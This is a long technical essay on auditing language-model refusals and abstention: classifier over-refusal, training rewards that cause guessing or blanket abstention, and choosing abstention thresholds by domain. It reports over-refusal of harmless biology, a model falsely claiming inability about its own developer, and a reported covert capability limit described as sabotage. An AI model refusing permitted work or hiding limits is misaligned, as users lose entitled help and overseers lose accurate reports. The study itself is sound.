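Before seeing any replies, people who know the subject should label each prompt as allowed, forbidden or not clearly covered by a policy. They should use the developer's policy to test whether the system does what its developer intended, and the deploying organisation's policy to test whether it suits the organisation's needs. A hospital may find that a model follows its developer's policy perfectly and still refuses too many questions about medicines.

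Fable 5's refusals of school biology in June were deliberate by the policy check, since Anthropic chose to block almost all biology. Anthropic also describes a *safety margin* of requests it blocks even though they are very likely harmless. These blocks are intentional false positives, so an audit should count them as over-refusals and record that the developer chose them.

The check by risk gives a less favourable result. In the small test, the launch classifier blocked at least as much of the school biology as of the virology, which suggests that it barely distinguished between them. A strict but well-placed boundary should have blocked much more of the virology. Sonnet 4.6 had a more sensible pattern on BioTIER, refusing 12% of ordinary biology questions, 38% of sensitive but harmless ones and 96% of hazardous ones.

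Caution and poor discrimination can therefore occur together, as they probably did at the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic decided how many harmless requests it was willing to block, but it had to block so many because its classifier couldn't separate them from the dangerous ones.

Inconsistent refusals are evidence of miscalibration only if the policy stayed the same. The model refused to define a k-mer in the same week that it discussed virus genomes, but Anthropic may have changed the classifier between the two conversations. Running each prompt and a few rewordings several times within the same hour would largely rule out such a change.

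Comparing versions of a model gives the best evidence when scores are available for both harmless and hazardous prompts. In November, Opus 5.5 answered 19 points more of the harmless prompts than it had before, while refusing about as many hazardous ones. Its additional earlier refusals had therefore added almost no protection, at least on BioTIER. Grok 4.7's change looks more like a looser threshold, because it answered slightly more harmless prompts and considerably more hazardous ones.

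Opus 5.5's earlier refusals may still have been useful. BioTIER uses single, direct questions, but Anthropic also wants its classifiers to withstand people who try to defeat them. A wide margin might have helped against those people in ways BioTIER doesn't measure. An auditor who makes this comparison should say which kinds of hazardous request it covers.

### Refusals worded as inability

When Fable 5's classifier blocked an exam question in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the user got an error message that the tool was "unable to respond" because the request appeared to violate the usage policy. A script that searches for phrases like "unable to" would classify this as a claim of inability, even though the stated reason was policy.

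If an auditor mistakes a policy refusal for a claim of inability, making the model attempt the task can compound the mistake. A model that refuses on policy grounds can usually do the task, so a successful attempt makes its "I can't" look like a false claim about its abilities. The auditor would then report that the model underestimates its skills in biology, when in fact its developer had blocked the request.

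A better way to audit refusals is to keep the task the same and change only the subject. If a model says it can't write a summary table about viral proteins but writes one about plant proteins, the subject caused the refusal. If it says it can't write tables on any subject but writes one when pressed, it is wrong about its own abilities. Anthropic used this method when it asked Claude 3 Sonnet to draw both a cat and a bomb.

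Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a similar contrast outside biology. Over an 86-turn conversation, a model analysed many companies and institutions without difficulty, but when Lee asked about its own developer or that developer's policies, it repeatedly said that the function was "not available" or that it would need internal documents. Lee studied only one conversation with one model, which isn't enough to show how common this is. In some cases, the model might really have needed internal documents, depending on what Lee asked.

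An auditor should therefore record the reason stated in a reply separately from what caused the model to decline. For example, even if Claude 3 Sonnet had been taught more about its drawing skills, it might still have denied having them when the subject was a bomb. If the subject caused the model to reply "I can't help with that", with no claim about skill, the reply is an ordinary refusal.

API records can show whether a classifier caused a refusal, since a blocked request has a distinct stop reason. With Fable 5, the API reports a blocked request as successful, so a script that checks only for errors will receive an empty answer and may mark it wrong. In Anthropic's apps, once a conversation falls back to Opus, it stays there unless the user switches back. An auditor who asks many questions in one conversation could therefore unknowingly test Opus on most of them. The classifiers also check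 files, search results and earlier messages, so each question needs a fresh conversation to avoid blocks caused by other material.

Suppose a classifier blocks 30 of 100 chemistry questions and Fable 5 gets 60 of the other 70 right. Its accuracy is 86% on the questions it answered, but 60% if the auditor counts the blocks as wrong answers. If Opus answers the blocked questions and gets 21 right, an auditor who doesn't check the logs will report 81%. None of these figures measures how well Fable 5 would have done on the blocked questions, and using the 60% would make the model look far more overconfident in chemistry than it is.

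Some safeguards don't produce a visible refusal. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first limited Claude Fable 5's help with AI development without telling users, and changed course after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic now lists those limits among the reasons for a visible fallback. While such a limit is hidden, an auditor sees only weaker answers in one subject and will probably conclude that the model lacks the skill.

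## Finding the training signals behind a domain's bias

An audit can show that a model over-claims in law and under-claims in history without showing why. The correction depends on the cause. A model that answers too many legal questions may overestimate its chance of being right, or it may estimate that chance accurately but answer even when it is low.

An explanation also has to account for the difference between the domains. Training that raises confidence by 10 points in every subject can't by itself create a gap between law and history, though it can change the sign of an error. For example, errors of −5 points in law and −15 in history would become +5 and −5.

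### Grading that gives nothing for abstaining

Some errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models should therefore make more errors on subjects full of one-off details than on subjects whose facts recur, such as capital cities. But pretraining tends to leave a model's probabilities fairly well calibrated, so the theorem predicts low accuracy on subjects full of one-off details, not over-claiming.

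On this account, the over-claiming comes from how developers score models afterwards. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks listed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose models and training methods by benchmark score will therefore tend to favor the ones that guess.

Kalai and colleagues tested this incentive on four frontier models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to about 14%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. The experiment involved no training, so it shows that the incentive exists but not how it affects a model.

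In another version, the prompt offered 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 per error. Without the agreement check, all four models scored below zero under those penalties, so they would have done better by abstaining on everything. This could be because the models have learned to guess or because they overestimate their chance of being right.

### The threshold that each reward teaches

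Developers can also use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries many replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model should then learn the threshold given by the break-even rule, p > (a + c)/(1 + c).

Suppose a developer trains a model on legal questions and gives 1 point for a right answer. The reward for abstaining, a, and the penalty for a wrong answer, c, are both zero, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero. On medical questions, the developer gives 0.5 for abstaining and takes away 1 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is (0.5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.75. If the model has a 60% chance of getting a legal question right, answering scores 0.6 on average and abstaining scores 0. For a medical question with the same chance, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and abstaining scores 0.5. The model should therefore answer the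 legal question and abstain on the medical one, although it is equally confident in both.

If the break-even probability for users is 0.5 in both subjects, this model answers legal questions it should decline and declines medical questions it should answer. Its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated, because these rewards train only the decision to answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common reward scheme, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, teaches a threshold of 0.5.

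However, trained models don't follow the rule smoothly. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), researchers trained separate models with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and an abstention reward of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 or 0. Those rewards correspond to thresholds of 0%, 5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, so coverage should have fallen gradually. Instead, it fell abruptly between the 0% and 5% thresholds and then hardly changed up to 50%.

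Two domains could therefore have very different coverage despite nearly the same reward, or similar coverage despite very different rewards. An auditor can't reliably infer a domain's reward from its coverage.

A single model may also have difficulty maintaining several separate thresholds. Moon cites an experiment in which a model was trained with the penalty stated in its prompt but responded only weakly to that penalty. A model trained with rewards that vary by subject has a similar task, though a subject may be easier to recognise than a penalty.

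### How one subject can silence another

The training method can also change the penalty a developer chose. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO, a popular method that samples a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight replies abstain, for a reward of 0, and the eighth is wrong. After the division, the wrong answer scores −√7, about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. Once answers become this rare, every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the learned threshold moves to 0.5.

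Che and colleagues also show how a hard subject can cause under-claiming in an easy one. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, and a model is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of maths questions. Answering gains an average of 0.6 points in history and loses 1 point in maths, so on an even mixture it loses 0.2 points per question. If the model can adjust only its general willingness to answer, training will lower that willingness in both subjects. A model that could adjust its willingness for each question separately would keep answering history questions.

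Under conditions like these, Che and colleagues prove that a model can drift towards abstaining on everything. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model, but this penalty has less effect as the model abstains more. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero because abstaining scores zero, so the model appears to be improving. The proofs don't fully cover ordinary language models, but in live tests, models stopped answering questions they could still solve within the first ten training steps.

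### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reasoning models often train on maths and code because a program can check the result. If every problem has an answer and the model is rewarded only for giving it, this training doesn't teach the model to notice when a question lacks information.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and tested them on unanswerable questions. Their "refusal rate" measures abstention, as it is the share of replies that say "I don't know". After training, it fell for all four models on all three test sets, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell from 30% to 8% on unanswerable maths word problems. Training on maths also reduced abstention outside maths, since one of the other test sets, SelfAware, consists of factual questions such as "where are all aliens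 located?"

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. These are the abstention rates after training:

| Model | Unanswerable maths, standard training | With 10% unanswerable | Unanswerable facts, standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
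| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

Changing only the maths training raised abstention on factual questions by as much as 93 points. This is the clearest published evidence that a training signal in one domain can alter behaviour in another. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But they gave the models no answerable factual questions, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 100% on SelfAware. The increase could reflect better judgement or severe under-claiming.

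The training data may also have encouraged some under-claiming. Another model, o3-mini, rewrote problems to make them unanswerable, and only 87% of its rewrites passed a hand check. If some of the rest were still solvable, training rewarded "I don't know" on problems with answers. After training, accuracy on ordinary maths problems mostly fell by a few points, and by up to 10 on one small set.

The reward also treats a faulty question differently from a hard one. "I don't know" earns 1 on an unanswerable problem and 0 on an answerable one, where a wrong answer also earns 0. Let u be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, and p the chance that the model gets it right if it is answerable. Answering pays when

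$$(1-u)\,p > u, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If the model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones and 10% are unanswerable, it should answer whenever p is above 11%. If it is certain that a problem is answerable, it should always guess. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) goes further and takes away a point for "I don't know" on an answerable question. A model trained on either reward could learn to spot faulty questions while guessing on hard ones, so an audit has to report abstention on faulty questions separately from abstention on hard ones.

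*AbstentionBench* found the same loss of abstention with more varied questions. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average. Both reasoning models learned by imitating worked examples of reasoning, not from a reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

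Tülu 3, a series of open models, has public checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from successive training stages, so abstention can be compared across them. On most kinds of unanswerable question, abstention improved during supervised training and then preference training, but got worse after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised training. This may be because the training data contained few such questions, as the benchmark paper suggests.

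The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution without stating this in their output. In such cases the model has some of the information it needs to decide whether to abstain, but training hasn't taught it to use that information.

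Both studies found that abstention fell well beyond the subjects used in training, whereas rewards for checkable answers would most simply predict the largest fall in maths and code. These rewards therefore explain a general habit of guessing better than they explain a gap between two domains.

### When a small reward for abstaining takes over

Search agents, which look for evidence before answering, show how the same reward can produce opposite errors. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require several searches. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention a fixed reward, which is also the break-even probability. Some runs began with the ordinary model, and others with a version that had already studied 5,000 examples of successful searching:

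| Reward for abstaining | Abstention, ordinary start | Abstention, trained start | Share of answers right, trained start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | | |
| 0.10 | 99.9% | | |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| 0.40 | | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| 0.60 | | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| 0.80 | | 44.1% | 74.7% |

When training began from the ordinary starting point, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining made the model abstain on nearly every question, whereas without any such reward it learned to answer 49% of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to "lazy refusal". Early in training, searching is hard and abstaining is easy, so the model learns to abstain for the small, certain reward before it learns to search.

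From the trained start, the model made the opposite error at the highest reward, 0.80. If it had followed the break-even rule, it would have answered only when it had more than an 80% chance of being right, so at least 80% of its answers should have been right, but only 74.7% were.

The two starting points could stand for two domains in the same training run. If a model starts with good skills in history and almost no skill in chemistry, the same reward could leave it guessing in history and abstaining on chemistry questions it could have learned to answer. Nobody has tested this by domain. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their method, which sets the reward for each question by the model's earlier success on it, could lead to more abstention on minority cultures and low-resource languages, but they didn't measure this.

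The form of the reward can matter as much as its size. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen3 model abstained on 3% of maths problems before training. After training with either of two standard scores for calibrated confidence, it abstained on about 99%, even though many of the problems were easy. With a third score, it abstained on 0.6%. A likely reason for the near-total abstention is that a pure calibration score gives full marks for a wrong answer or a non-answer with zero confidence, which is easier to produce than a right answer. Che and colleagues avoid this by also rewarding correctness.

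### Preference training and confident wording

Developers also train models on comparisons between replies. People or other models pick the better of two replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices and then scores new replies. If they pick confidently worded replies more often than they should, the model trained on those scores will learn to sound confident.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that reward models tended to give higher scores to replies with high stated confidence, regardless of their quality. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes confident errors to preference training, but offers no experiment.

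If raters reward confidence equally in every subject, models should state more confidence everywhere, and their overconfidence should look worst where accuracy is lowest. This pattern is hard to distinguish from the hard-easy effect. A real difference between domains would require raters to judge subjects differently, for example by preferring firm answers about programming and cautious ones about medicine. Models would then over-claim in programming and under-claim in medicine, but this remains a conjecture.

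In the Tülu 3 results, abstention mostly improved during preference training, which is evidence against the idea that this stage always makes models bolder. But a model can abstain more often and still express too much confidence when it does answer, so the results don't rule out an effect on stated confidence.

### Unfamiliar facts and "I don't know" examples

When a developer trains a model on correct answers to questions the model can't yet answer, it may learn the facts, but it may also learn to answer when it lacks the facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that training on new facts can lower the rate of false statements at first and raise it later. A company that trains a model on thousands of its own legal documents could make the model over-claim about law in this way.

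*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general account. A model's reply to an unfamiliar question tends to resemble the replies that training attached to unfamiliar examples. The model invents an answer if those examples had confident answers, and abstains if they had "I don't know". *R-Tuning* (2023) teaches abstention by checking which training questions the model already gets right, labeling the others as uncertain, and training on both. The paper reports that the habit of expressing uncertainty carried over to other tasks.

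This predicts that a few "I don't know" examples in one subject could change the default for unfamiliar questions in every subject. It also predicts under-claiming when the labels are out of date. If a developer labels questions by whether an early version of a model can answer them, and the final version can answer more of them, training on those labels teaches the final version to decline questions it can answer.

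The amount of such training is a poor guide to its effect. When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of abstentions in their supervised examples from 10% to 30%, the abstention rate stayed between 11% and 13%. They also added unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning:

| Share of unanswerable questions | Abstention, ordinary start | Abstention, trained start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
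| 10% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 1.8% |

The same data made one version of the model abstain on half the questions but barely affected the other version. So an auditor who learns that 30% of the training questions in a domain were unanswerable can't predict from that whether the model will abstain too often in that domain.

### Refusal examples concentrated in a few subjects

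Safety training could produce a similar bias in refusals. If most of the requests a model learns to refuse concern pathogens, poisons and hacking, it may associate the vocabulary of those subjects with refusal. The model would then refuse harmless questions about viruses more often than harmless questions about plants, however well it knows either subject. The BioTIER results fit this pattern, but deliberate caution or separate classifiers could also explain them. The results don't show which training examples were responsible.

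Whether refusal training in one subject spreads to others may depend on how a model represents refusal internally. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one pattern of internal activity, called a direction, largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open models. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If subjects share this direction, refusal training in biology could also raise refusals in chemistry. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found several independent directions that control refusal. Different subjects could therefore rely on different mechanisms, but the paper doesn't show that they do.

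### Familiarity mistaken for knowledge

A familiar name may also lead a model to answer a question when it lacks the information. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, the model gave a made-up answer about Batkin.

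The process can also go wrong on its own. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default of declining to answer, even though the model didn't have the answer. By this account, over-claiming should be worst in subjects where the names are familiar but the model has learned few of the details. Researchers have found over-confidence in rare programming languages, which could be an example.

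Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, look for a related problem in whole tasks. They asked four models to write science, technology, engineering and medical tasks that they were confident of solving, and then to confirm that the tasks were feasible. Next they altered each task by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15%. Each model then either attempted the altered task or called it infeasible. These are the shares it called infeasible:

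| Model | Science | Technology | Engineering | Medicine | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 66% | 84% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 88% | 64% | 79% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 96% | 42% | 55% | 40% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 31% | 37% | 42% | 46% |

Kale and Nadadur's results don't establish their conclusion that the models had memorised similar problems and mistaken recall for ability. A model that rejects an altered task may have overstated its ability on the original or may be understating it on the new version, and the study doesn't report which tasks the models could solve. The researchers also checked only 10% of the alterations by hand, so some may have made a task impossible.

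The original tasks had also received two favourable judgements before the test began. A model with unstable judgements would reject some of them on a third try even if they were unchanged, so the study needed to retest the unaltered tasks as well.

This problem looks serious on a second measure in the paper, the share of pairs judged differently among each original task and its three altered versions. If all the originals count as feasible, Mistral's 96% in science implies a score of at least 0.48, but the paper reports 0.34. Either the calculation is wrong or Mistral also rejected many of its own unaltered tasks, in which case the alterations weren't the reason it rejected the altered ones.

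The paper names science and medicine as the worst subjects. Science has the highest average, at 84%, but medicine ties with technology at 61%, and Mistral's lowest rate is in medicine.

### Which causes researchers have tested across domains

To show that a training signal causes a bias in one domain and not another, researchers need to change the training in one domain and measure the rest. Few studies have done this:

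| Candidate cause | Closest test | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No credit for abstaining | Models trained with different rewards | No rewards that differ by subject |
| Rewards for checkable answers | Maths training, measured on factual questions | No answerable factual questions |
| Preference for confident wording | Reward models that score the same reply with different confidence | No breakdown by subject |
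| Training on unfamiliar facts | Models trained on known and unknown facts | No comparison with untouched subjects |
| "I don't know" examples that spread | Unanswerable maths, measured on factual questions | No answerable factual questions |
| Refusal examples in a few subjects | Changes to a model's internal activity | No change to the subjects used in training |
| Familiarity mistaken for knowledge | Changes to a model's internal activity | No change to training |

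Only two tests directly changed training in one domain and measured the effect in another. Both are from Shi and colleagues, who trained on maths, and in both the effect spread to the other domain instead of making the two diverge. The break-even rule implies that different rewards make domains diverge, but this still needs to be tested by experiment.

### Tests without access to training

An auditor who can only ask a model questions can still narrow the list of causes. The most useful step is to separate the model's threshold from its confidence. For each domain, the auditor finds the confidence level at which the model answers about half of the questions. If this level is 40% in law and 80% in medicine, and confidence is well calibrated in both, the model is applying different thresholds, which suggests that the rewards or abstention examples differed by subject. If the level is the same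 in both but the signed errors differ, the problem is in the confidence itself.

The kinds of question that a model declines also help to tell causes apart. The auditor needs answerable questions that the model gets right when it must answer, answerable ones that it gets wrong, and unanswerable ones:

| Cause | Questions it can answer | Questions it gets wrong | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
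| Reward for right answers only | Answers | Guesses | Guesses |
| Reward for spotting faulty questions | Answers | Guesses | Abstains |
| "I don't know" training that spread too far | Often abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| Refusal training tied to a subject | Often refuses | Often refuses | Often refuses |

Liang and colleagues report a *false-unknown rate*, the share of answerable questions the model answers with "I don't know". Like the abstention rates from *Know2Guess*, it doesn't show how many of those questions the model would have answered correctly, so the auditor also needs the answers the model gives when it is required to answer.

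To test whether a subject's vocabulary matters, the auditor can put the same problem in different settings. For example, savings that grow 5% a year and bacteria that grow 5% an hour require the same arithmetic. If the model solves both problems equally often but is less confident about the bacteria, or refuses to discuss them, the subject's vocabulary is responsible. This comparison holds accuracy and format fixed, which the studies of signed error across subjects didn't do.

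To test for the effect of familiarity, an auditor needs questions about both well-known and little-known details of famous and obscure people. The auditor then compares questions that the model answers with similar accuracy. If the model is much more confident about a little-known detail when the person is famous, familiarity with the person is probably inflating its confidence.

Kale and Nadadur's test would also be more informative if the auditor asked about the unaltered tasks several times, made only one kind of alteration at a time, and required the model to attempt every task. The repeated questions would show how often the model's judgements change by chance, and the attempts would show whether a changed judgement made the model's claim more or less accurate.

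### Tests with training checkpoints

With access to checkpoints, an auditor can run the same questions before and after each stage of training. A stage that affects every subject needs a different explanation from one that affects a single subject, so the auditor should subtract the average change elsewhere:

$$\text{specific shift}_d = \Delta e_d - \text{mean of } \Delta e \text{ in the other domains}$$

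Here Δe is the change in signed error. Suppose that reinforcement learning on maths moves the signed error in maths from +2 to +12 points, and the average in other subjects from −4 to 0. The general shift is 4 points, and the shift specific to maths is the remaining 6. Accuracy also needs checking. If it rose from 70% to 80% in maths, mean confidence must have risen by 20 points, from 72% to 92%.

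Comparing checkpoints shows which training stage changed the model, but a stage usually combines many kinds of data and reward. An auditor with access to the reward model can also use it to score pairs of replies that differ only in how confidently they are worded. If confident wording raises the score more in programming than in medicine, preference training is a plausible cause of a gap between the two domains.

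The strongest test is to retrain the model with one domain's signal changed. Researchers could train one version on accuracy alone in every subject, and another with the 0.5 reward for abstaining and the penalty of 1 for wrong answers added only in medicine. Under the break-even rule, the threshold in medicine should rise from 0 to 0.75 and the threshold in law should stay the same. If abstention in law also rises, the training signal in medicine has affected behavior in law.

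In the medical example, training a third version of the model would show whether it matters that the reward depends on the subject. This version would get the new reward on the same number of questions, chosen at random from all subjects. If the gap between medicine and law appears only when the reward depends on the subject, that reward caused it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a control for a similar question. Two versions of a model see prompts with the same range of stated thresholds, but the reward follows the stated threshold in only one of them and always uses a threshold of 0.75 in the other.

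Each version needs several runs, because small differences at the start can determine whether a model collapses into abstaining. The auditor should also track coverage and required-answer accuracy in each domain throughout training, since the average reward can rise while a model stops answering questions it can still solve.

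## Choosing between one abstention threshold and several

Training can leave a model with different thresholds for answering in law and in medicine. Whether the thresholds should differ depends on how often its answers are correct at a given confidence score in each domain and how serious mistakes are there.

| Situation | Best choice |
|---|---|
| A score means the same accuracy in every domain, and the costs are the same | One threshold |
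| The same score means different accuracies in different domains | A threshold per domain, or one threshold on scores recalibrated by domain |
| Mistakes or abstentions cost more in some domains | A threshold per domain, even with perfect calibration |
| The operator promises a maximum error rate in every domain | A stricter threshold where the promise requires it |
| Abstention rates differ between domains, and nothing else is wrong | No change |

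### Chow's rule

The case for a single threshold goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which examines when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow's rule is to accept the most likely class if its probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise to reject the input. If the probabilities are exactly right, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

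Under the break-even rule, answering a question gains p(1 + c) − c − a on average compared with abstaining, which depends only on the chance p of being right and the values c and a assigned to a wrong answer and an abstention. If those values are the same in every subject, a law question and a history question that each have a true 70% chance of being answered correctly have the same expected gain, so the subject doesn't affect the decision once that chance is known.

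An operator may not be able to say how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that one threshold is still optimal if the operator sets a maximum error rate over all answers, or a minimum share of questions to answer. Questions exactly at the threshold may need a random choice. Suppose a system answers law questions when its chance of being right is above 60%, and history questions when it is above 80%. If it dropped 100 law answers with a 65% chance of being right and answered 100 history questions with a 75% chance instead, it would give the same number of answers with about 10 fewer errors.

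The threshold for answering a single question is usually lower than the target accuracy across all answers. If a system's chances of being right are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, and at most 10% of its answers may be wrong, it can answer every question where its chance of being right is above 80%. Those answers will be right 90% of the time on average, though some will have nearly a 20% chance of being wrong.

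### When the same score means different accuracies

The maths and history model breaks Chow's main condition. It states 80% confidence on everything, but is right on 65% of maths questions and 95% of history questions. These are its scores on 100 questions from each subject:

| Policy | Penalty of 3 (threshold 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −40 + 80 = +40 | −250 + 50 = −200 |
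| Decline everything | 0 | 0 |
| Answer history only | +80 | +50 |

With a single threshold, the model answers everything at a penalty of 3 and declines everything at a penalty of 9, so it misses the best result in both cases. No other threshold on the raw score would help, because every question has the same score and the model must answer all of them or none.

Setting the threshold above 80% in maths and below 80% in history gives the best result in both columns. Recalibrating the scores to 65% in maths and 95% in history and then applying one threshold works equally well. The recalibration has to take the subject into account because 80% is already correct for the even mixture, so a correction fitted to the pooled results would change nothing.

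More generally, let $g_d(s)$ be the share of answers with raw score s that are right in domain d. If that share rises with the score, the best cut on the raw score is

$$s_d = g_d^{-1}(t),$$

where t is the break-even probability. If a model over-claims by 10 points at every level in law and under-claims by 10 in history, a break-even of 0.75 means a cut of 0.85 in law and 0.65 in history. One cut of 0.75 on the corrected scores would make the same decisions. Recalibration also gives users an accurate number, and the operator can change the penalty without working out every domain's cut again.

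A miscalibrated model doesn't always need several thresholds. Franc and colleagues show that a score only has to rank questions correctly by risk. Under the earlier hard-easy rule, confidence moves half a point from 70% for each point that accuracy does. If this rule held for every question in every subject, a raw confidence threshold of 0.725 would correspond to a break-even accuracy of 0.75 everywhere, so a model with no other miscalibration would need only that one adjusted threshold.

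Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) argued for several thresholds in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. In their example, a classifier's probabilities are too high for one class and too low for another in the region where the two overlap. Using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second recovers the correct decisions, which no single threshold can do. Their thresholds depend on the predicted class, while a domain threshold depends on the question, but the same reasoning applies to any groups whose scores err in different directions.

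To set the thresholds, Fumera and colleagues start by rejecting nothing. At each step they raise whichever threshold gains the most accuracy per extra rejection, until they reach a limit on rejections. They tested this on 5,820 pixels from images of English farmland, which two classifiers labeled as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. At rejection rates up to 20%, five thresholds gave higher accuracy than one.

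That result is weaker than it looks, because the thresholds were chosen on the same test pixels used to measure accuracy, and five adjustable thresholds can fit the quirks of a dataset better than one can. The theorem that several thresholds can always do at least as well as one holds because setting them all to the same value gives Chow's rule. It also doesn't guarantee that thresholds estimated from limited data will do better on new questions.

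### What happens on mixed questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from a dataset called SQuAD, then tested it on a mix of questions from SQuAD and five other datasets. When the model assigned its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the others. If the reward for a right answer equals the penalty for a wrong one, the system should show the SQuAD answer and withhold the other, which a single threshold cannot do because both have the same score.

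Kamath and colleagues then trained a *calibrator*, a small separate model that predicts whether an answer is right. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Its training data came from SQuAD and one other dataset, and the test mixed SQuAD with a third. These are the shares of questions that each method could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right:

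| Method | Share answered |
|---|---|
| One threshold on the model's probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Best possible with the same model | 74.9% |

Without passage length, the full calibrator's share fell to 51.7%. Passage length differs greatly between the datasets, so it probably served partly as a substitute for a domain label. When all the questions came from SQuAD, or none did, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the plain threshold. The single threshold failed mainly because the questions came from a mixture of datasets, as the maths and history example would lead us to expect.

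A calibrator can still fail outside the domains it was fitted on. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, researchers trained a selector on TriviaQA to judge answers from Qwen3-14B. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector answered 30.9% with an error rate of 14.5%, while the original model's calibrated P(True) score answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. When the researchers applied the selector and its calibration unchanged to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, it did better than the P(True) filter but worse than declining every question.

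Each score is an average over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. A negative average means that the share of right answers fell below the threshold for at least one of the two. Part of the shortfall could come from the grading, since exact matching can reject valid answers. Even so, a threshold tested on one set of factual questions may not work on another.

### When mistakes cost more in some domains

Even a perfectly calibrated model needs different thresholds when the penalty for abstaining varies. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with an abstention penalty k that varies by input. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a right one has none, the system should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 1 − k. The threshold is 0.9 if k is 0.1 because an expert is available, and 0.6 if k is 0.4 because the user has nobody else to ask.

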